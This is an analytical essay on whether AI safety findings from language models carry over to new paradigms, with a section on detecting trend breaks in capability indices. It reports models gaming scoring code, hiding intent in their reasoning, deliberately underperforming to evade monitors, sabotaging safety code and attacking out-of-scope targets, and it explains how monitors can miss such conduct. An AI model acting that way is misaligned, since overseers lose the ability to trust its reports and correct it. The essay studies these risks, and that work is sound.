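Reward training can also reinforce tricks the developers never intended. METR documented this in June 2025 while testing o3. One task was to make software run faster. Instead, o3 searched the running program for the answer the scoring code had already worked out, returned it, and disabled a step the timer needed to be accurate. It exploited the scoring in about 30% of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of more than 1,000 attempts at METR's broader set, possibly because it could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked ten times whether such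 a trick was what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the cheating.

Older systems that didn't use language did similar things. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes's essay on safety under the next paradigm, describes a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a boat in the racing game Coast Runners that circled to hit bonus targets and never finished the race. The shared cause is strong optimisation of a score that only approximates what the developers want. Brain-like AGI and Silver and Sutton's agents would also learn mainly from reward, so this finding should carry over strongly.

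Byrnes expects the problem to get worse. An LLM asked to help make paperclips draws on what people normally mean by such a request. A brain-like AGI would get its desires from a reward function written as computer code and pursue what the code rewards, whether or not the programmer intended it.

Some LLM behavior probably depends on human text. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. They think the model had learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too. A system that never learned from human writing might cheat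 without misbehaving elsewhere.

### Readable reasoning

Developers use other models to search a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while one with access only to its actions caught 60%.

An LLM's reasoning is readable partly because it can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate results. It also learned to write from people, and developers have mostly avoided training it to hide anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues (2025) called this readability an opportunity for safety, but warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

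OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. For reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model that can change its reasoning on request can probably also leave things out of it.

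Other tests check whether the reasoning reveals misconduct. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to other software. When researchers asked it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

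Six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3% of its chains in that research. Another model was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times. The chains behind the 0.3% figure were longer than Astra's, which makes control harder, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%.

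The causes have also been hard to identify. The March research found that training with checkable rewards made models much worse at controlling their reasoning. In November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reward training can improve that control, as can training on model-generated text. They also found that models reason better without writing anything down when they are better at predicting text, and after some changes to the network's design. They expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. Extrapolating from the March result would have predicted the wrong direction, even though the paradigm had not changed.

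One such design is the looped transformer, which OpenAI used for part of Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that an ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once before writing output. A looped one passes the token through the same block several times first, so some of the reasoning never becomes text. Studies have found that this can match a standard design with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives every company a reason to copy it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

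Developers can also train models to produce reasoning that is easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their final output. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative. So readability depends partly on developers' choices, at least while models still write out their reasoning.

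Written reasoning was never a complete record either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used only 25% of the time. It also reports that in a British government simulation, a monitor missed 19% of Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained why, though a plausible justification could mislead a monitor. OpenAI hasn't published the number of cases, so the gap might be unreliable.

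Readable reasoning would probably disappear under any of the three main proposals. V-JEPA 2-AC plans by comparing lists of numbers, without writing any text. A brain-like AGI might talk to itself as people do, but it could also form plans without putting them into words. Readable reasoning is already becoming a weaker safeguard in LLMs, so a developer who relies on it has a problem even if premise 1 is false.

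A related finding should also hold under a new paradigm. Baker and colleagues also penalised their model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. This happened because training against a detector rewards evasion as well as good behaviour, and the same could happen in any system that learns from reward.

### Good behaviour learned from human text

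LLMs are mostly helpful and polite, which many people find reassuring. For example, *How hard a problem is alignment*, an Alignment Forum post, says its author has become more optimistic over the past half-decade, "primarily because of properties of LLMs" and progress in aligning them. Such optimism carries over only if the next paradigm has those properties.

In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested where the behaviour comes from by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices in test scenarios from 45% to 9%, while adding text about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The models were small and the scenarios artificial, but the experiment varied only the text about AI, so it is good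 evidence that LLMs learn some of their behaviour from pretraining text. OpenAI also attributes part of Astra's improved alignment to changes in its pretraining data.

#### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks this inheritance is almost the whole reason today's LLMs don't scheme, that is, pretend to cooperate while planning to betray people. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and grumpy or incoherent behaviour. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shares are 60%, 2% and 38%. Training on human ratings removes the third kind, but raters can't tell the first two apart, so the training can't change the ratio between them. The shares become about 97% and 3%, still 30 to 1. The ratio is favourable because the model learned from human writing, where kind people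 seldom turn out to be plotting.

An AI that learned only from reward would not start with that ratio. Byrnes gives the example of watching a stranger queue for ice cream. Most people feel some pull to fit in, but an agent without social drives would learn only that queuing is a way to get ice cream. Punishing such an agent for harming people might teach it not to harm them, or only to avoid getting caught. He concludes that a next-paradigm AGI that seems kind is almost certainly pretending, unless it was built with techniques nobody has invented yet.

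He estimates that about 99% of an LLM's competent behaviour comes from imitation. In an example he calls somewhat made up, a model's chance of producing a correct proof is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training with checkable rewards. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten of improvement, or 95%. But most of those 47 are needed just to produce readable mathematics. Whether a model produces an honest proof or a trick that fools the checker could depend largely on the last few, so the calculation is weaker evidence that the model's conduct comes from pretraining than that its competence does.

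Byrnes also predicts that more training with checkable rewards will make LLMs less trustworthy. The evidence from Astra is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. But in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Telling Astra more explicitly which targets were out of bounds reduced its rate substantially.

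No experiment tests his larger claim, because nobody has built a brain-like AGI. His argument is most convincing for a system that learns from reward alone. If Greenblatt is right that developers would add a lot of imitation to any new method, the system would also inherit some human conduct, though more reward training could dilute it. But *Success without dignity*, a 2023 essay by Holden Karnofsky, points out that pretraining could give a model the concept of fooling its supervisor as well as the concept of doing what the supervisor hopes for.

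Byrnes is less pessimistic than this may suggest. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward system with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Programmers would write the AI's reward function, so they could copy the genome's solution if they understood it. He works on this problem, and his results would be useful mainly if premise 1 is true.

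### Reading a model's internals

As written reasoning becomes less reliable, developers have more reason to look inside the network. A result from OpenAI shows how this can work. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues had already trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

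Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in June 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, each ideally with one meaning. They compared the features before and after the harmful training. One feature that stood out was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the harmfully trained model behave better. Retraining that model on a few hundred harmless examples also repaired it.

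The method needs only access to a neural network's activity, so it should work on most of the proposed replacements. Maes and colleagues, for example, used simple probes to read physical quantities from LeWorldModel's internal representation. However, Wang's team understood their feature by reading the text that activated it, and a model that learned from video would have no text to read and probably no such character. People would have to identify its features from scenes or actions, and might find it much harder to recognise something like an intention to deceive.

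If a network learns continually, the meaning of a feature might also change within days of researchers identifying it, so they would have to keep checking their labels.

The table gives the verdict for each group. It treats the replacement in its pure form, without an LLM as a component.

| Finding | Feature that produces it | World models | Brain-like AGI; learning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
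| Systems exploit flaws in their reward | Strong optimisation of an imperfect score | Partly: a planner could exploit errors in its own predictions | Strongly |
| Reasoning is readable | Working in human language, with little room to reason unwritten | Hardly | Hardly |
| Behaviour is mostly decent | Imitation of human text | Hardly | Hardly |
| Researchers can find meaningful features inside | Access to a neural network's activity | The method strongly, the labels hardly | The method partly, while labels may go out of date |

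### Guardrails in LeCun's design

LeCun thinks his approach would be safer than LLMs because developers could build limits into it. An LLM learns its limits in training, and a cleverly worded request can sometimes get around them. LeCun's system would choose its actions by minimising a total cost:

cost of a plan = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking guardrails

The system would predict the state of the world after each step of a plan and add a penalty if any predicted state broke a rule. A household robot holding a knife, for instance, might face a large penalty for moving its arm quickly near a person. Developers would write the rules into the planner, so no request could override them.

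This is an advantage for hazards that engineers can describe precisely. But the guardrail checks predicted states, so it is only as reliable as those predictions. Since a JEPA usually predicts something like the average outcome, a person who might step left or right could be missing from both places in its prediction, and a dangerous movement would then pass the check.

LeCun's 2022 plan for human-level AI includes a fixed module for basic drives and a learned "critic" that estimates future costs. In 2023, Byrnes argued that this design could be safe only if somebody solved the hard technical problem of what to put in the fixed module so that the system really cares about people. LeCun had suggested drives that might make it sociable or empathetic, but had not shown how to write them.

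*Foom & Doom 2* argues that the learned critic is also a problem. The critic's estimate may be wrong for a plan unlike any the system has tried, and the correction comes only after the system carries out the plan. That is too late if the system has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own rules.

LeCun could answer that engineers would add such rules gradually, as they do for other machines. That seems reasonable for household robots. But for a system that could outthink its designers, a rule against "harm" would need a definition of harm that holds up when the system searches hard for loopholes, which is the same problem as reward exploitation. LeCun's guardrails would therefore help most with the weaker systems that his company is likely to build first.

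### Working on today's systems anyway

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano argued for research on "prosaic" AI alignment, which means making AI safe on the assumption that developers will build AGI with roughly the techniques they already have. He thought such an AGI was plausible and could arrive soon, leaving little time to prepare. Researchers can also experiment on existing techniques, which they can't do with techniques nobody has found. If current methods can't be made safe, that would be worth knowing too.

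His later work is a useful test because the field changed after it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two short clips looked better. Five years later, developers used the same idea to turn text predictors into chatbots. It still worked because it needs only behaviour that people can compare and a system that learns from reward.

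A weakness survived along with the method. In the same project, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hold itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Byrnes adds that training on ratings works well for LLMs because pretraining has already produced most of the model's behaviour, and the ratings only adjust it gently. He expects the method to fail in a system that has to learn all its behaviour from reward. The history therefore supports Christiano more on methods than on how safe the results would be.

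Greenblatt says most of his work makes no strong assumption about the paradigm, except that developers can train the AI and that progress won't be too sudden. He works on AI control, which consists of methods for keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it wants to, such as having a weaker but trusted model check its actions. An AI of any design has to act through computers or machines, and developers can record those actions.

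*Foom & Doom 2* disputes that such checking would work on an AI that learns as it goes. After such an AI has spent six months building up a company, a weaker supervisor could not judge one of its decisions in isolation, because the decision would depend on everything it had learned. Checking 0.1% of the decisions properly would take nearly as much work as checking them all. This objection is serious for long projects but weaker for plainly forbidden actions, such as copying the AI's files to an outside computer. Control would also help less if the new paradigm arrived suddenly, because a trusted LLM can't supervise something far more capable than itself.

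A reader who sees a 50% chance that the LLM lineage suffices should roughly halve the value of safety work that helps only with LLMs, but hardly discount work on reward exploitation. Byrnes puts the chance near zero, so it makes sense for him to leave LLMs to others.

### Rules that count computing power

Several laws use the amount of computation in training to determine which AI models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if it is capable enough.

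*Foom & Doom 1* implies that training a brain-like AGI would take 2 × 10^22 operations, which is 1/500 of the EU's threshold. Greenblatt's expectations imply that training would exceed the threshold.

| System | Operations in training | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | 2 × 10^22 | 500 times below |
| A human childhood, on the middle estimate | 3 × 10^23 | About 33 times below |
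| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Twice as high |
| A new method combined with imitation, as Greenblatt suggests | At least 10^26 | At least 10 times as high |
| Greenblatt's inefficient first version, at 1,000 childhoods | 3 × 10^26 | 30 times as high |

If Greenblatt is right, the threshold would catch the first AGI of a new paradigm, though perhaps not the cheaper ones that followed. If Byrnes is right, lowering it would not help much, because a threshold low enough to catch his system would also cover training runs that small research groups can afford. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train such a system once the method is known, so he thinks knowing where the big data centres are is only slightly useful to governments. He considers restricting the research itself hopeless, and notes that US export controls on an algorithm failed to stop it spreading and that courts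 struck them down.

The Act has two other gaps for a system like his. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Byrnes's AGI would need only a fifth of that compute, and a JEPA that produces only internal representations might not count at any size. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that developers put on the market, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone releases a product.

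Laws can also use revenue as a trigger. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A small company with a new method that needs little computing would meet neither test. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules should apply to whole companies according to how much they spend on AI research. That would cover an unusual project inside OpenAI or Google, however little computing it used, but not an independent group of ten people with ten chips.

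Rules can also apply once a model shows a dangerous ability in tests, as in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then isolated the model more strictly and monitored all its work. This kind of trigger suits a change of paradigm best because it doesn't depend on how the system works. But OpenAI adopted the framework voluntarily, and somebody has to think an obscure system is worth testing. An AI that keeps learning could also acquire a dangerous skill after being tested for it, so a single test before release would not be enough.

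Some rules depend on a feature of LLMs, such as written reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report on monitorability, and the EU's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The developer of a system with no written reasoning would have little to put in the filing. A broader rule could require developers of any system to explain how overseers can tell what it is trying to do.

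## Telling whether a new paradigm has arrived

Regulators, developers and forecasters can respond to a new paradigm only if they notice it. The arguments over o3 and GPT-6 Astra showed how easily people can relabel a surprising result afterwards. Relabeling is harder if they have written down in advance which observations would count as evidence of a new paradigm, and how large they would have to be.

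### What to look for

The thresholds in this table are judgements. A reader could reasonably set them higher or lower, so long as they do it before seeing the results.

| Observation | Threshold | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of system beats LLMs at equal computing power | It needs a quarter of the computing power or less, its advantage grows over a hundredfold range of sizes, and a second group confirms this | The new design will probably displace LLMs | Small tests can favour the wrong design, and a badly tuned LLM flatters its rival |
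| A score lands far above the trend | Three records in a row above the 95% prediction interval | The leading systems are improving in a new way or at a new rate | The cause may be more spending, practice on similar tests or faster research |
| Leading developers move their largest training runs to the new approach | Two of them give it more than half of the computing power in their largest run | The people with the most money at stake believe in it | It comes late, and a system that needs little computing power would never trigger it |
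| An ability that critics named in advance appears only in the new system | The system matches typical people while the best LLM stays below half their level for 18 months | LLMs lacked something important | The ability may be narrow, or LLMs may catch up later |
| LLM progress stalls while inputs keep growing | The record stays below the prediction interval for a year while training compute at least quadruples | Premise 1 is more likely to be true | Tests can run out of hard questions, and companies can hold back their best models |

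The first threshold allows for ordinary progress. Developers already halve the computing power needed for a given result every 8 to 11 months. A system that needs half as much as an LLM is therefore less than a year ahead, and one that needs a quarter as much is 16 to 22 months ahead. A growing advantage, like the transformer's over the LSTM, matters more than a large but fixed one.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects something that would pass this test. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him betting on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". But Altman risked nothing by saying this to a room of students, while moving OpenAI's largest training run to an unproven design would be very expensive. The third row therefore counts training runs rather than executives' statements.

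Large training runs are a late signal of a new paradigm. Google published the transformer in June 2017, and both Google and OpenAI had built prominent language models on it by the end of 2018, about a year and a half later. In Byrnes's scenario, this signal might never appear, because his system could train on ten chips.

#### Abilities named in advance

Robot control, LeCun's example, is the clearest case of an ability that a critic named beforehand, and LLMs have recently improved at it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for Astra. Anthropic says in its 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that Fable 5.2 did better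 than most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

These are mainly the developer's own results, and a simulated arm is easier to control than a robot in a real kitchen. If the results hold up, they count against premise 1, or at least against using robots to support it. They also show why the fourth row has an 18-month wait, since anyone who had concluded from Fable 5.1's score that LLMs couldn't control robots would have had to withdraw the claim at the next release.

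Continual learning would be a better sign that a new paradigm has arrived. No LLM on sale today gets steadily better at one job over six months without its developer releasing a new version, and customers would notice if a system did. A critic who chose this sign would have to say whether an LLM that keeps notes on its mistakes counts as learning continually.

#### How long a stall has to last

A short plateau is weak evidence that a paradigm has reached its limits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points, although companies had spent the year buying chips. Anyone who had taken that year as proof that LLMs were a dead end would have given up on them about six months before the first reasoning models appeared.

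### Testing for a break in a trend

The second and fifth rows depend on a prediction interval, which is the range in which the next result should fall if the old trend still holds. A result outside it is evidence of a structural break, meaning that the process behind the numbers has changed. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the measure, the period and the shape of the trend before looking at the new result.
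2. Fit the trend to the old results.
3. Measure how far the old results scatter around it.
4. Calculate the interval for the new date and check whether the new result lies inside.

For a straight line, the interval is

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

n is the number of old results, and s is their typical distance from the line. d is the number of years from their average date to the new date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the old dates from that average. The multiplier t depends on n and on how sure one wants to be. The 1 inside the square root accounts for the scatter of the new result itself, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and d²/S for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead one predicts.

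#### Working through the ECI

Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record, from o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5). A straight line through them rises 14.2 points a year, and s is 1.16. For 9 November 2026, the date of Fable 5.2, the line predicts 167.9. With 13 results, t is 2.20 for a 95% interval, d is 1.18 and S is 3.39:

2.20 × 1.16 × √(1 + 0.08 + 0.41) = 3.1

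Fable 5.2 should therefore have scored between 164.8 and 171.0. It scored 173.4, according to thezvi's newsletter review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The table adds Astra and applies the same test to 2024, using the five models that set the record between March 2023 and June 2024, before reasoning models existed.

| Date | Model | The trend's prediction | 95% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
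| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 129.2 | 124.3 to 134.1 | 136.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 129.8 | 124.4 to 135.3 | 142.7 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 165.3 | 162.3 to 168.3 | 166 or 167 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 167.9 | 164.8 to 171.0 | 173.4 |

The test would have flagged the reasoning models at once, even with only five earlier results. This is encouraging, although the 2024 scores come from today's version of the index, and a forecaster at the time would have had rougher figures. Astra followed the trend, but Fable 5.2 scored 2.4 points above the top of its interval. Adding Astra to the fit leaves the top of the interval at 171.0.

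#### Whether Fable 5.2 is a jump

A jump in Greenblatt's sense is at least two years of progress at once, which is 28 points at 14 points a year or 30 at 15. Fable 5.2 fell far short of that. It beat the next-best model on thezvi's list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by 3.6 points, or about three months of progress. A model released that day would have needed a score of about 198 to qualify. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra wasn't a jump either, because it took 13 months, a rate of about 16 points a year.

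Reasoning models didn't meet the two-year threshold either. Between June and December 2024 the record rose from 130.0 to 142.7, which is about eighteen months' progress at the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI found for the earlier period. Since the rise took six months, the largest change of method in the index's history added about one extra year of progress. Two years is a demanding threshold, and a new paradigm could arrive without reaching it.

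Scores on single tests move much more than the ECI. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness rose from 30% to 63% in the six weeks before Astra's release, while the ECI record rose about four points. Fable 5.2 has since reached 79%. Scores also depend on the settings. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 38.6% in that harness at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. A threshold for a test like this has to specify the harness and the effort level, because changing either could change whether a model meets it.

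#### What one outlier is worth

Even if the trend hasn't changed, about one result in 40 will land above a 95% interval by chance. New ECI records arrive about seven times a year, so someone who checks every one has roughly a one-in-six chance of at least one such false alarm in a year. The table's threshold is therefore three records in a row above the interval.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, may already be a second case. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it as one of the two models at the top of the index. It has presumably passed Gemini 4 Carbon's 169.8, which would put it near or above the upper edge of the interval.

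Waiting for three records takes about five months, which is a real drawback because Byrnes allows at most two years between a new paradigm's first impressive result and superintelligence. A forecaster can wait, but someone responsible for a company's safety precautions should probably start asking questions after the first outlier.

Published scores for the same model also shift by about a point. Epoch AI first put Astra at 167, while Lee puts it at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee has GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, while the list of records has it at 161.1. An error of one point would still leave Fable 5.2 outside its interval, but an error of two and a half points would put it inside. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it is least certain for models far above GPT-5, the ones that matter here. For example, Epoch AI's 90%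 range for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

A different mix of tests in the index could also create an outlier or remove one. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 on the mathematics tests but 164 on the software tests, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The six-point gap between Astra's scores equals five months of progress.

#### Breaks with other causes

Even a real break in the trend might not come from a new paradigm. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a METR report estimating that AI now speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The ECI record rose 10.9 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, 1.8 times the 5.9 points expected from the earlier trend. The close match with METR's figure is probably a coincidence, because research also needs chips, which AI assistants can't supply by working faster. But a speed-up of this size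 could account for much of the excess, and it would come from LLMs helping to develop LLMs.

A smooth acceleration can also look like a break if the test assumes a straight line. Epoch AI dealt with this in its April study by fitting eight curves to each measure, including separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more result and repeated. To stop a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, some versions of the analysis filled in a score for every day between records.

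Two separate lines predicted best overall on the three measures that had sped up, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. With a dozen or two records, it's impossible to tell whether the trend broke abruptly in 2024 or progress sped up gradually without knowing how the systems work.

High scores also may not mean that a model can do real work well. Hong's team gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A break in the index would therefore be weaker evidence of a change in the work that most definitions of AGI refer to than of a change in test results.

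#### When a stall would show

If no model beats 173.4, the bottom of the prediction interval, which rises with the trend line, will pass that score in early July 2027, nearly eight months after Fable 5.2 appeared. Adding the year in the fifth row makes July 2028 the earliest date on which the test could show a stall. Any earlier claim that LLMs have hit a wall would have to be based on something other than this trend.

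### Bets and dated predictions

A few people have already committed themselves in public, with dates.

| Commitment | What would settle it | Deadline | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus against Miles Brundage | AI systems can perform at least 8 of 10 listed tasks | End of 2027 | Marcus thinks Astra might meet one or two |
| "Is Attention All You Need?" | A transformer-like model leads on most language benchmarks | 1 January 2027 | Open, with transformers favoured |
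| Rodney Brooks's "next big thing" | General agreement that AI has a successor to deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts it as fulfilled, by LLMs |
| A forum commenter's checkpoint | Whether LLMs have fully automated AI research | 2030 to 2032 | Open |

#### The ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage make a bet at ten-to-one odds. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is fair for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. Forecasters were much less confident that he would win. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

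Besides learning new video games, the tasks include understanding a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so for him to win, AI has to manage at least one of these three. A reader replying to Marcus and Brundage objected that this is well beyond AGI, since very few people could do any of the three.

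Diario TI reports that Marcus gave his estimate of one or two tasks in September, while disputing a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had arrived. One more task, turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, now looks closer. thezvi reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents did this in 30 hours for a single, extremely long proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

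The bet is a good test of how fast AI is improving but a poor test of premise 1. It covers AI systems of every kind, so Brundage would also win if a brain-like AGI appeared next year and did all ten tasks, and Marcus could win even if LLMs took over most office work.

#### The transformer wager

In 2022, the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether a "transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most natural language processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet that it won't. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the chance that Frankle is right at 98%, though from only 19 forecasters. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, put it at 64%.

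With about six weeks left, 98% seems closer to the truth. No leading language model in sight is known to be anything other than a transformer, and even Astra, with its unusual looped design, is one. A trader on Manifold asked how the judges would treat hybrids, so doubts about the wording may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

Frankle could win the wager even if a new paradigm had arrived, because the wager concerns only the network's design. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so world models could replace LLMs entirely without Frankle losing. Reasoning models changed the trend in 2024 without affecting the wager, and one Manifold trader stopped betting against Frankle because he expected researchers to stop looking for new designs and concentrate on reward training. The result on 1 January should therefore hardly change anyone's p.

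#### Brooks's prediction

Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He reviews the list every January, and in 2024 he wrote that this prediction had come true in 2023, with ChatGPT and similar systems.

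Brooks's timing was impressive, but LLMs are deep neural networks, so on a literal reading they are not "beyond deep learning." He had not said what would be too similar to deep learning to count, and he judged the prediction himself. He was open about his reasoning and pointed out that the key paper had appeared before he made the prediction. Even an honest forecaster who sets a date can leave it unclear whether a new paradigm has arrived.

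#### The 2030 to 2032 checkpoint

The commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed this checkpoint for fully automating AI research and said missing it would be a "huge update" towards needing a new paradigm. How large the update would be depends on how confident one was that LLMs would meet the checkpoint.

Suppose someone starts with a probability p = 0.5 that LLMs suffice for full automation, and thinks that if they don't, there is a 5% chance that another kind of AI achieves it by 2032. If they gave LLMs an 80% chance of achieving it by 2032, assuming LLMs suffice, then seeing no full automation by that date lowers p to 0.17. If they gave a 50% chance, p falls only to 0.34. So reaching 2032 without full automation should lower p far more for people who expected LLMs to achieve it early than for people who thought LLMs would take until 2040.

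"Fully automate" also needs a definition before 2030. METR estimates a speedup factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, meaning that people and AI together work about twice as fast as people would alone. This does not show whether the work could continue without the people.

### What outsiders cannot see

All these tests are harder to apply if nobody outside the company knows how the leading system is designed. Leading developers publish scores but few details of their designs. Thezvi found no meaningful difference between the description of training in the document accompanying Fable 5.2 and the descriptions for earlier models. This is weak evidence that the training method is the same, because a short standard summary might not change even if the method did.

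The secrecy matters because a score above the trend is a reason to raise p if Fable 5.2 is an LLM trained in the usual way, but a reason to lower p if it contains something fundamentally new. Outsiders assume it is an LLM trained in the usual way, probably correctly, but they can't check.

A company could also see a break long before anyone else. The explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's internal version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Anthropic fits two connected lines to the scores and uses the ratio of their slopes to detect acceleration. The internal scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

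Companies can keep a new method secret for only so long, because competitors copy what works and some of them publish. DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. That delay is tolerable for forecasting, though it would take up a good part of the warning time in Byrnes's scenario. The delay could also be longer next time if the new method depends on hardware that smaller companies can't afford.

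Some prediction markets depend heavily on disclosure. Manifold, for example, has a market on whether transformers are the last breakthrough needed for AGI, which will resolve based on statements from leading researchers and documented developments at the main companies. These researchers and companies have products to sell and reputations to protect, so the result may depend on what they find convenient to say.

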